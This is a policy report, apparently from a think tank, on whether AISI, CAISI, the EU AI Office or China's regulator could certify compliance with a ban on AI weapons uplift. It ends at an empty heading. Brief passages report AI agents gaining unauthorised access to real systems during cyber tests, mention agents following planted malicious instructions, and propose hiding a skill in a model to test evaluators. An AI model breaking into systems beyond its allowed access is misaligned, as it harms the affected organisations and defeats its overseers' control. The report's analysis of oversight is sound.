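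Korbak says that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers it fired, including clear violations of its policies on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR. The company has also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

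The other two cases have less to do with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been given access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

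OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company may reasonably dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and working with outside evaluators creates more chances to mishandle them. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its remaining staff now have a reason to tell METR less.

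An evaluator with full access to a developer's files still needs engineers to explain them and to mention any experiments that nobody wrote up. A law that compels access should therefore specify what employees may tell an evaluator and protect them from being fired for doing so.

The field is small, and people move between its organizations. Wang led a team at AISI before she returned to OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean a tester may be judging a future employer.

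### Accreditation and pooled funding

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than developers, choose the auditor for each AI audit. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and help finance them with fees from developers that opt in. The proposal is partly a response to *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the paper predicts will erode the independence of federal agencies that might otherwise do the testing.

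Neutral assignment and shared funding are the parts most like the Gujarat reforms, so they are probably more important than accreditation. The weak point is the opt-in, which has the same flaw as voluntary access, so an uplift ban would need compulsory fees and audits. Compulsory fees are feasible. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires listed American companies to fund the board that inspects their auditors, although each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

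A clearinghouse wouldn't fully escape the president's influence either. Whoever runs it could refuse to accredit a strict auditor or steer a favoured company towards a lenient one. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make steering harder. But a lottery needs a reasonably long list of qualified firms, and for nuclear weapons or advanced virology there may be only one or two.

Accreditation is more useful for screening out incompetent evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. The same outside evaluator had built all the tests, which were mistakenly left connected to the internet even though the models were told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one case, which it found only after gathering transcripts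 to share with METR, another outside evaluator.

Evaluators also have to protect secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A certifier's contractor might hold dangerous test answers or models without safeguards, which would make it a more attractive target.

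An accreditation body could give evaluators a practical exam. The international chemical weapons inspectorate sends laboratories samples with undisclosed contents and approves only those that identify the contents reliably. An AI accreditor could train a model to hide a harmless skill and see which evaluators find it. This would test competence far better than reviewing an evaluator's staff and paperwork. Other states could help set the exam.

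### Would another state accept the certificate?

States already accept certificates based on private firms' work. Many governments authorise classification societies, which are specialist firms paid by shipowners, to survey ships and issue safety certificates on the government's behalf. Foreign ports generally accept these certificates, but they can send an inspector aboard and detain a dangerous ship. A foreign government has no similar way to inspect a frontier model in a developer's data centre.

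An allied government might accept a contractor's tests if the institute signed the finding and had repeated some of the tests itself. A rival would want to know more about the contractor. China, for example, would probably treat a certificate based on RAND's work as American government evidence, since RAND gets most of its money from the US government. An evaluator with clients in many countries might be more credible than a national institute, because no single government could easily ruin it. A government could still refuse the evaluator access or deny its staff security clearances.

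Letting the states that rely on a certificate choose who does the rechecks would help more. They could pick from an internationally accredited list, and a common fund could pay the evaluator at a fixed rate. The evaluator would then have a reason to satisfy the governments that doubted the first result. But the home state would have to let a firm it didn't choose test its most valuable models, and it might agree only if the work was done on its own territory and covered a narrow set of tests. Without some right to choose the evaluator, a foreign government would have to trust both the institute and the contractor it hired.

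## What if the certifying government also promotes its own AI companies?

A government that promotes its AI companies has a reason to clear their models, and outsiders can look for this bias by comparing how its institute treats domestic and foreign models. CAISI's tests of Chinese models look technically fair. But it has published several full reports on Chinese models and apparently none on an American model since 2024, so other states can't tell whether it would be as blunt about an American company.

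### The cost of an honest finding

Under a ban on AI weapons assistance, a finding that a model exceeds the threshold would hurt the government in two ways. The developer would have to withdraw or restrict a very expensive product, so the government would lose some of the growth, tax revenue and military advantage it expected. The finding would also put the state in breach of the treaty. Most inspectors don't have this problem, since closing a dirty restaurant, for example, doesn't violate an agreement with another country.

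Officials could give in to this pressure without lying. Testers have to decide whether a partly successful laboratory protocol counts as a success, and whether a result close to the threshold needs a second trial. A government that wants the developer to pass can find a defensible reason to settle both questions that way.

A treaty could at least reduce the legal risk of reporting a failing model, though not the commercial loss. States could agree that a government is not in breach if it reports the failure and fixes or withdraws the model within, say, 30 days. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes to a scheme run by NASA usually escape a penalty.

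### CAISI's duties to industry

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out CAISI's present mandate. Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. It must also resist burdensome foreign rules and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The tests under an uplift ban would be international standards too, so CAISI would have to push for tests that suit American developers and then use them to judge those developers.

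NIST has kept these duties under CAISI's new name. They include assessing the abilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but CAISI's instruction to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour covers only adversaries' systems, even though American models could have such flaws too.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. A move would follow the spirit of the nuclear rules on separating regulators from promoters, but the new department might have its own interests. For example, the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department wants to use their models.

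A government may also favour some of its companies over others. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that some developers have donated large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. A foreign government would therefore want to know whether CAISI treats a donor's model the same way as one from Anthropic, which has fought the administration in court.

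### Britain courts the companies it tests

Britain's conflict of interest is different because most of the developers whose models AISI tests are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet. Ministers mainly want these companies to invest in Britain.

AISI's parent department also runs much of the UK government's effort to promote its AI industry. In the first year of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers set aside up to £500 million to back British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit, committed £2 billion to expanding national computing capacity, and designated five "AI Growth Zones" to speed up data centre construction. The government counts £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, including about £22 billion from Microsoft.

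The government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and the sharing of technical information with AISI. It isn't legally binding, so OpenAI could withdraw if AISI embarrassed it.

AISI has nevertheless continued to report that it can break these companies' safeguards. A finding against an American model would also harm Britain less than the United States. AISI would find it harder to stay independent if it had to judge a British company in which the Sovereign AI Unit had invested.

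### A test for equal treatment

Other states can't read officials' minds, but they can check whether an institute treats domestic and foreign models alike. It would have to do so in four ways:

1. **Selection.** It chooses models by a rule that ignores nationality, such as testing every model above a certain capability.
2. **Method.** It gives them the same tasks, time and computing, with comparable safeguard settings.
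3. **Publication.** It publishes the results in the same detail and by the same deadline, whatever they are.
4. **Language.** It draws the same conclusion from the same score.

Outsiders can judge method and language from published reports, but to judge selection and publication, they also need to know about tests the institute never published. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register before recruiting patients. Registration makes missing results easier to spot. An institute could register every evaluation on the day it starts, hiding the model's name until release if necessary.

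An institute that is equally lenient to everyone would pass this test. It detects favouritism, not low standards.

### CAISI's record before June 2026

In late 2024, under its original name, CAISI published joint reports with AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It doesn't appear to have published a full report on an American model since, despite dozens of evaluations. By August it had released five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

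Those reports include American models for comparison, and CAISI mostly tests both groups the same way. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

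The next DeepSeek report was more flattering. CAISI (2026) fixed its benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and judged the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI also reported that the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese AI look bad would probably have left those results out.

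Bias could still enter through the choice of comparison. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's model with that of GPT-5.4 mini, because other American models were either much weaker or much more expensive per unit of text. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, and found that DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both comparisons are defensible, but they give very different impressions of the model's relative cost.

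Public statements about the tests have been less fair than the tests themselves. Lutnick announced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". He also treated DeepSeek's lower scores, including on hacking tasks, as a weakness. Under an uplift ban, some of the results he celebrated, such as the higher hacking scores, would count against the American models.

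### What changed after June

Reports on Chinese models continued after the White House's June order to stop publishing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. A joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July, a week after the model's release.

Despite the halt on publishing, the GLM-5.2 report names American models and gives their scores. One test measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible goals, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 41% and GLM-5.2 reached 21%. For these runs, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters.

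CAISI's tests of safeguards were less symmetrical. It tested the American models as customers get them, with their developers' filters, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which excluded any filters on Z.ai's own service. This is reasonable for a model that anyone can download. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, although a determined user could remove it, so the report may overstate the Chinese model's safety.

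AISI's separate tests support CAISI's result on cyber. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Opus 4.6, AISI on its narrower hacking tasks and CAISI on its overall cyber measure. The two institutes are fairly unlikely to have marked the model down by the same amount, though allied governments could share a bias.

The Kimi K3 assessment is less informative about American models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which they don't name in the text, completed 28.5.

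Neither report says whether any American model is too dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents don't answer this either. Transformer found that the documents for their summer models listed several flaws found by AISI and none found by CAISI. American developers can submit closed models through the White House's secret August framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that officials are handling Chinese models separately.

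| Part of the test | CAISI before June 2026 | CAISI since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Unclear: it tested many American models but published no list | Unclear for the same reason |
| Method | Mostly equal | Mostly equal |
| Publication | Unequal: full reports since 2025 only on Chinese models | Unequal, and now apparently by order |
| Language | Mixed: fair reports, partisan statements by the Commerce secretary | Fair in the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |

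The June order therefore changed less than its critics suggest, because the imbalance in publication already existed. Some of that imbalance has an innocent explanation, since CAISI can download a Chinese open model without permission but sees unreleased American models under agreements that protect trade secrets. That explanation is much weaker once the American model is on sale.

Political control has also delayed the release of unfavorable test results about Chinese models. In the Just Security article, a former State Department official who wants restrictions on these models writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. The official also complains that AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026.

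CAISI could quickly repair much of its record by measuring uplift from one leading American model and one leading Chinese model with the same method and publishing both results in full. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) offers a draft method it could use. Other states would learn more about CAISI's fairness from this comparison than from further reports on DeepSeek.

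### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the closest precedent for a regulator certifying a national champion's product to the rest of the world. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of the best-selling airliner from Boeing, one of America's largest exporters. Congress had removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, so the FAA didn't formally have the conflict of interest that CAISI has now.

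The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but didn't tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know. The pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. Foreign regulators did limited checks of their own and largely relied on the FAA's work.

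In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA said it saw no basis for doing the same, then grounded the plane on 13 March, after most other major regulators. That October, a panel of American and foreign experts reported that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

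Foreign regulators relied less on the FAA afterwards. The European regulator reviewed the repaired design itself, flew its own tests, and cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the plane until January 2023. Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

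The Boeing case is stronger evidence against delegation than against promotion, because Boeing hid important facts from its regulator. But that concealment doesn't explain why the FAA waited after making its own December estimate. The FAA had no formal duty to promote the industry, and it still clearly wasn't strict enough.

Recovering from a false AI certificate would be harder than recovering from the flawed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Foreign regulators could ground the MAX at their own airports within hours, but no state can that quickly stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Investigators also knew which aircraft had crashed, but after a chemical attack they might never learn which model had helped the attackers.

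### A government that is also a target

The best reply to these concerns is that governments also fear terrorism, so they have their own reason to want honest tests. The MAX shows that such a motive isn't always enough, since American airlines were flying dozens of the planes. It still matters, but how much depends on where the harm would fall.

Let B be what the home state gains by clearing a model, D the expected harm worldwide, and s the share of that harm that falls at home. A government that cares only about its own country gains from a false certificate when

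B > s × D

Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing a model is worth $20 billion to its home country and that the model adds $100 billion of expected harm worldwide. If the danger is a contagious pathogen and a quarter of the harm falls at home, the country loses $5 billion overall, so its government should refuse. If the danger is cyberattacks aimed mostly abroad and only 5% of the harm falls at home, the country gains $15 billion overall, while other countries lose $95 billion.

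The reply is therefore strongest for biological weapons, since no government can count on keeping an epidemic outside its borders.

It is much weaker for cyber tools. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days that autumn, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee is campaigning against Chinese AI, but the case shows that victims can be in a different country from the developer. Some governments also tolerate attacks on foreigners. Russia has mostly left ransomware gangs alone, some of which write software that skips computers set to Russian.

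Self-spreading attacks are an exception, because they can harm the country that developed the tools they use. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which used the same stolen NSA tool as WannaCry, cost the American companies Merck and FedEx hundreds of millions of dollars each.

The US government will sometimes hurt an American company over cyber risks, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But according to the Brennan Center, the order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. That might protect Americans from foreign hackers, but it wouldn't protect people in other countries from American hackers.

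Even for biological weapons, a government may want accurate test results without wanting to share them. If a test turns up a worrying result, the government can have the developer quietly strengthen the model's filters while continuing to certify compliance. Because the government fears an epidemic, other states have good reason to believe that it tests seriously for biological weapons assistance, but less reason to believe its certificate.

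## Does the EU AI Office have the powers a certifier needs?

The EU AI Office has most of the legal powers a certifier would need. It can demand a model's weights and study the model with the same access as the developer's own engineers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order the model off the European market. AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent for access and can't issue orders. But no EU law requires the Office to decide whether a model gives weapons uplift, and the Office has hired outsiders to help it measure uplift.

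### The powers in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Other articles let the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, check that developers comply.

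| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model | A majority of the panel agrees |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an interface, source code or other means | The documents were insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
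| 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For risk reduction, an evaluation has already raised a serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

Articles 91 to 93 use the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. For a company with €30 billion in yearly turnover, the largest fine would be €900 million. A developer in a close race might pay that, so the Commission's power to have the model withdrawn is probably the stronger threat.

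The Act is vague about access, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the systems that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that get in the way of a proper evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, which would help a certifier a lot by keeping the test questions secret from the developer.

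The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Act's list of powers over these models doesn't include such emergency measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has exceeded its powers.

A developer can release a model in Europe without the Office's approval, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission intervenes. Under a ban on AI weapons assistance, a certifier would want releases to require its approval, so that a slow or overworked office would delay a model rather than let it go out unchecked.

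### What became enforceable in August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act with a law called the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

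The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of 27 July, shows no amendment to the power to evaluate models.

### The Code of Practice

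Article 55 is short, so the Commission had outside experts write a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Signatories must consider CBRN and cyber risks for every model with systemic risk, along with loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines both CBRN and cyber risk in terms close to weapons uplift. CBRN risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use these weapons, and the definition of cyber risk is similar.

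The Code sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Each developer sets its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable and explains why. One company might accept a model that doubles a novice's chance of growing a pathogen and another might reject it, yet both could be complying with the Code. A foreign government told only that both companies had complied would know very little about the risk from either model.

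Signatories must send the Office a general safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report with their test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for the worst disruption of infrastructure and within 15 days for some other harms. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

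OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds companies that sell general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU without signing, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

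The model reports could be very useful to a certifier, since they should contain the developer's evidence on uplift. The Office can compare that evidence with its own test results and ask for whatever seems to be missing.

### The first four months

The Office prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these its "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where discussions aren't enough.

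The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Skipping those developers is sensible for a regulator with few staff, but a certifier would have to ask every developer the same questions, or other states would suspect it of favouritism.

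The most serious cases so far concern AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. AISI or CAISI could only have asked the companies to volunteer more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is studying the companies' replies.

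The Commission has not announced any evaluation in which it compelled a developer to give access to a model. Its best power is therefore untested, and nobody knows how long a developer could use the courts to delay handing over its weights.

### Staff and contractors

In spring 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office then added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if the new staff and the whole safety unit work on frontier models, they number about half of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommends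 for this work by 2030.

The Office has turned to contractors for weapons expertise. The EU AI Act Newsletter put the whole programme at €9.08 million across six contracts, one of them for CBRN risks. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the CBRN work, with SecureBio and the French group SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that over three years the consortium will model how attacks might happen, propose thresholds, build tests and assess frontier models. In its tender, the Commission also asked for tests that only it can see and for uplift studies on request.

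The budget won't pay for many such studies. An even split would give the CBRN contract about €1.5 million for three years, roughly the cost of one laboratory trial with 280 novices.

The contractors also have other clients. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and SecureBio (2026) says it already had a contract with CAISI. Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, ran the large CBRN trial with Amazon. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject them. A strict ban on experts with such contracts might leave it with almost nobody who knows how to run these tests, but a certifier should at least publish the contracts it decided were not disqualifying.

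### Outside experts who can raise an alarm

The scientific panel gives the Office some protection from its superiors. The Commission chose the panel's 60 members, who mostly work at universities and serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members from outside the EU, including Americans, Canadians and a Chinese researcher. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that if a simple majority votes to issue an alert about a model, the Commission may demand information, evaluate the model or take measures against it.

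An alert doesn't force the Commission to act, but it would make it harder for a commissioner who ignored a dangerous model to claim she hadn't been warned. Neither AISI nor CAISI has an outside body with this role.

The panel is not fully separate from the contractors, since its members include Adam Gleave, who runs the subcontractor FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, another subcontractor. Both would have a conflict of interest if the panel had to decide whether the consortium had missed something. Members' declarations of interest are public, so the panel could exclude them from that vote.

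### The Commission promotes AI too

The Office would clearly fail the nuclear rules on separating regulators from promoters. Virkkunen is responsible for both enforcing the AI Act and promoting the EU's "tech sovereignty", which includes helping European AI companies catch up. In 2025 she described the goal as "making the EU a true AI Continent" (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

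The Office also combines the two jobs. It has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt AI, and its lead scientific adviser works on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models.

So far this conflict has probably had little effect on frontier models, because most of their developers are American and the Commission has no stake in them. That could change, because the Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. If the model uses all its parameters on every token, it would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about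 four trillion tokens, a modest amount for a model of that size.

The Office might then have to judge the Commission's own flagship model. Because anyone could download it, a finding of no uplift would have to be based on its capabilities rather than its safeguards. If the Office found too much uplift, the Commission would have to cancel the release of a model it had presented as proof of Europe's abilities.

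With American models, the pressure comes from the US government. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, who fears that it will treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The Commission might reasonably hesitate to withdraw an American model during a trade dispute. An outsider couldn't easily tell whether the Commission had held back because the model was safe or because it feared tariffs.

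### What the Act leaves out

The Act doesn't apply to AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The Office might therefore have no right under the Act to see models that a company uses only internally.

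The scope of the research exclusion is disputed. Lawyers told Euronews that it puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents outside the Act because both happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. If the Commission goes ahead and the companies appeal, EU judges will have to settle the question, and a ruling for the Commission would be better for a certifier.

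A bigger problem is that the Office judges how well a developer manages risk. A developer could run good tests, add reasonable safeguards, write an honest report and fully comply with Article 55, even though its model gave more uplift than a treaty allowed. The EU would need to write the treaty's threshold into law and forbid the sale or internal use of any model above it. The Office's existing powers of access would then be very useful for checking compliance.

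The Office could give other governments some of its evidence. The Act protects trade secrets but allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Such an agreement would be much easier to reach with Japan than with China.

### Could one body certify for 27 states?

Euratom, the European nuclear community, shows that a regional body can inspect on behalf of its members. Its 1957 treaty makes the European Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. The inspectors work for the Commission, not for the states they visit, and can enter any place where people handle this material at any time. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models include no such right of entry, and most of the developers are outside the EU, in California.

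Euratom has the same conflict of interest as the AI Office, since its treaty also requires it to help build up the nuclear industry. The United States nevertheless agreed in 1958 to let Euratom inspect American-supplied nuclear material. But when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's six members, all of them in NATO, would be inspecting themselves.

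The compromise was an agreement, in force since 1977, under which Euratom keeps its own inspectors and the IAEA verifies their findings, partly through its own measurements. The two bodies now share equipment and laboratory work to avoid duplication, but the IAEA still draws its own conclusions. An AI treaty would probably need a similar arrangement. Allies might accept the Office's certificates without further checks, while China or Russia would want someone else to repeat some of the tests.

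A single certifier for the EU would still be better than 27 separate ones. Most member states have no frontier developer and couldn't afford to test a frontier model. A French minister who wanted Mistral's model cleared would have to persuade the Commission, which is barred from taking instructions from any government. A false certificate would also endanger all 27 countries, so the certifier's own jurisdiction would bear a larger share of the harm than if France had certified the model alone.

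The Office couldn't certify every model, though. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so France would have to answer for the models its armed forces use. Euratom has the same gap, because its inspectors may not check material meant for defence.

### Can legal power replace weapons expertise?

The Office's legal powers help most when the developer already has the evidence. If a company has run an uplift trial, the Office can demand the raw results and pay a virologist to read them, which is far cheaper than running a new trial. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, so the Office could run the eight-week laboratory trial, which is too long for the 30 days of access under the American order. But the developer wouldn't have to wait for the result before selling the model.

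The Office is already fairly close to having the cyber skills it needs. For biology, it has a capable consortium but too little money. For chemistry, the consortium includes none of the laboratories in Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany that the international chemical weapons inspectorate trusts to analyse samples. Adding one would be an easy improvement.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Commission's own scientists know a great deal about measuring uranium and plutonium, because they do it for Euratom, but they don't design warheads. France is the only EU member that does, and it can't safely share that knowledge with the other 26. Even if the Office forced a developer to hand over a model, it would have to ask France whether the model's answers about warhead design were right, and the rest of the world would have to trust France's answer.

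Outside the nuclear field, the EU's lack of expertise looks easier to fix than the British and American institutes' lack of legal powers. The Commission could double the CBRN budget with a few million euros and hire from the same small group of specialists as everyone else, whereas AISI and CAISI need new laws that their legislatures have so far failed to pass.

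## Could China's filing and security assessment system certify compliance?

China's system couldn't currently certify compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance, because its compulsory tests barely cover weapons. But it has the power that AISI and CAISI lack, since a Chinese company normally can't open a chatbot to the public until it has gone through a government review. The regulator could add weapons tests to that review fairly quickly, though getting other governments to believe the results would be much harder.

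### Who has to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven central government ministries and agencies, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

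A draft from April 2023 would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public. The final version limited the duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice that still includes most chatbots. But the wording shows that the authorities were worried about influence over crowds, and a model's ability to help one person grow a pathogen would not by itself trigger an assessment.

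### From the developer to Beijing

The process works roughly like this:

1. The developer tests its own model against the national standard, or hires another organisation to do it.
2. It sends the assessment report to its local cyberspace office, along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The local office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the national CAC.
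4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it is satisfied, it completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.
5. A developer that doesn't satisfy the reviewers changes the model and tries again. If it launches anyway, regulators can warn it, order corrections and suspend the service.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs only local registration. Under Chinese law a filing is a notification, but it works much like a licence. The Measures set no deadline for the review and list no grounds for refusal, so a developer may not know why its application has stalled.

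By 31 October 2026, developers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). No other country has put nearly as many AI services through a government review. But the CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day, so its reviewers can't be studying each model for long.

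### What the tests measure

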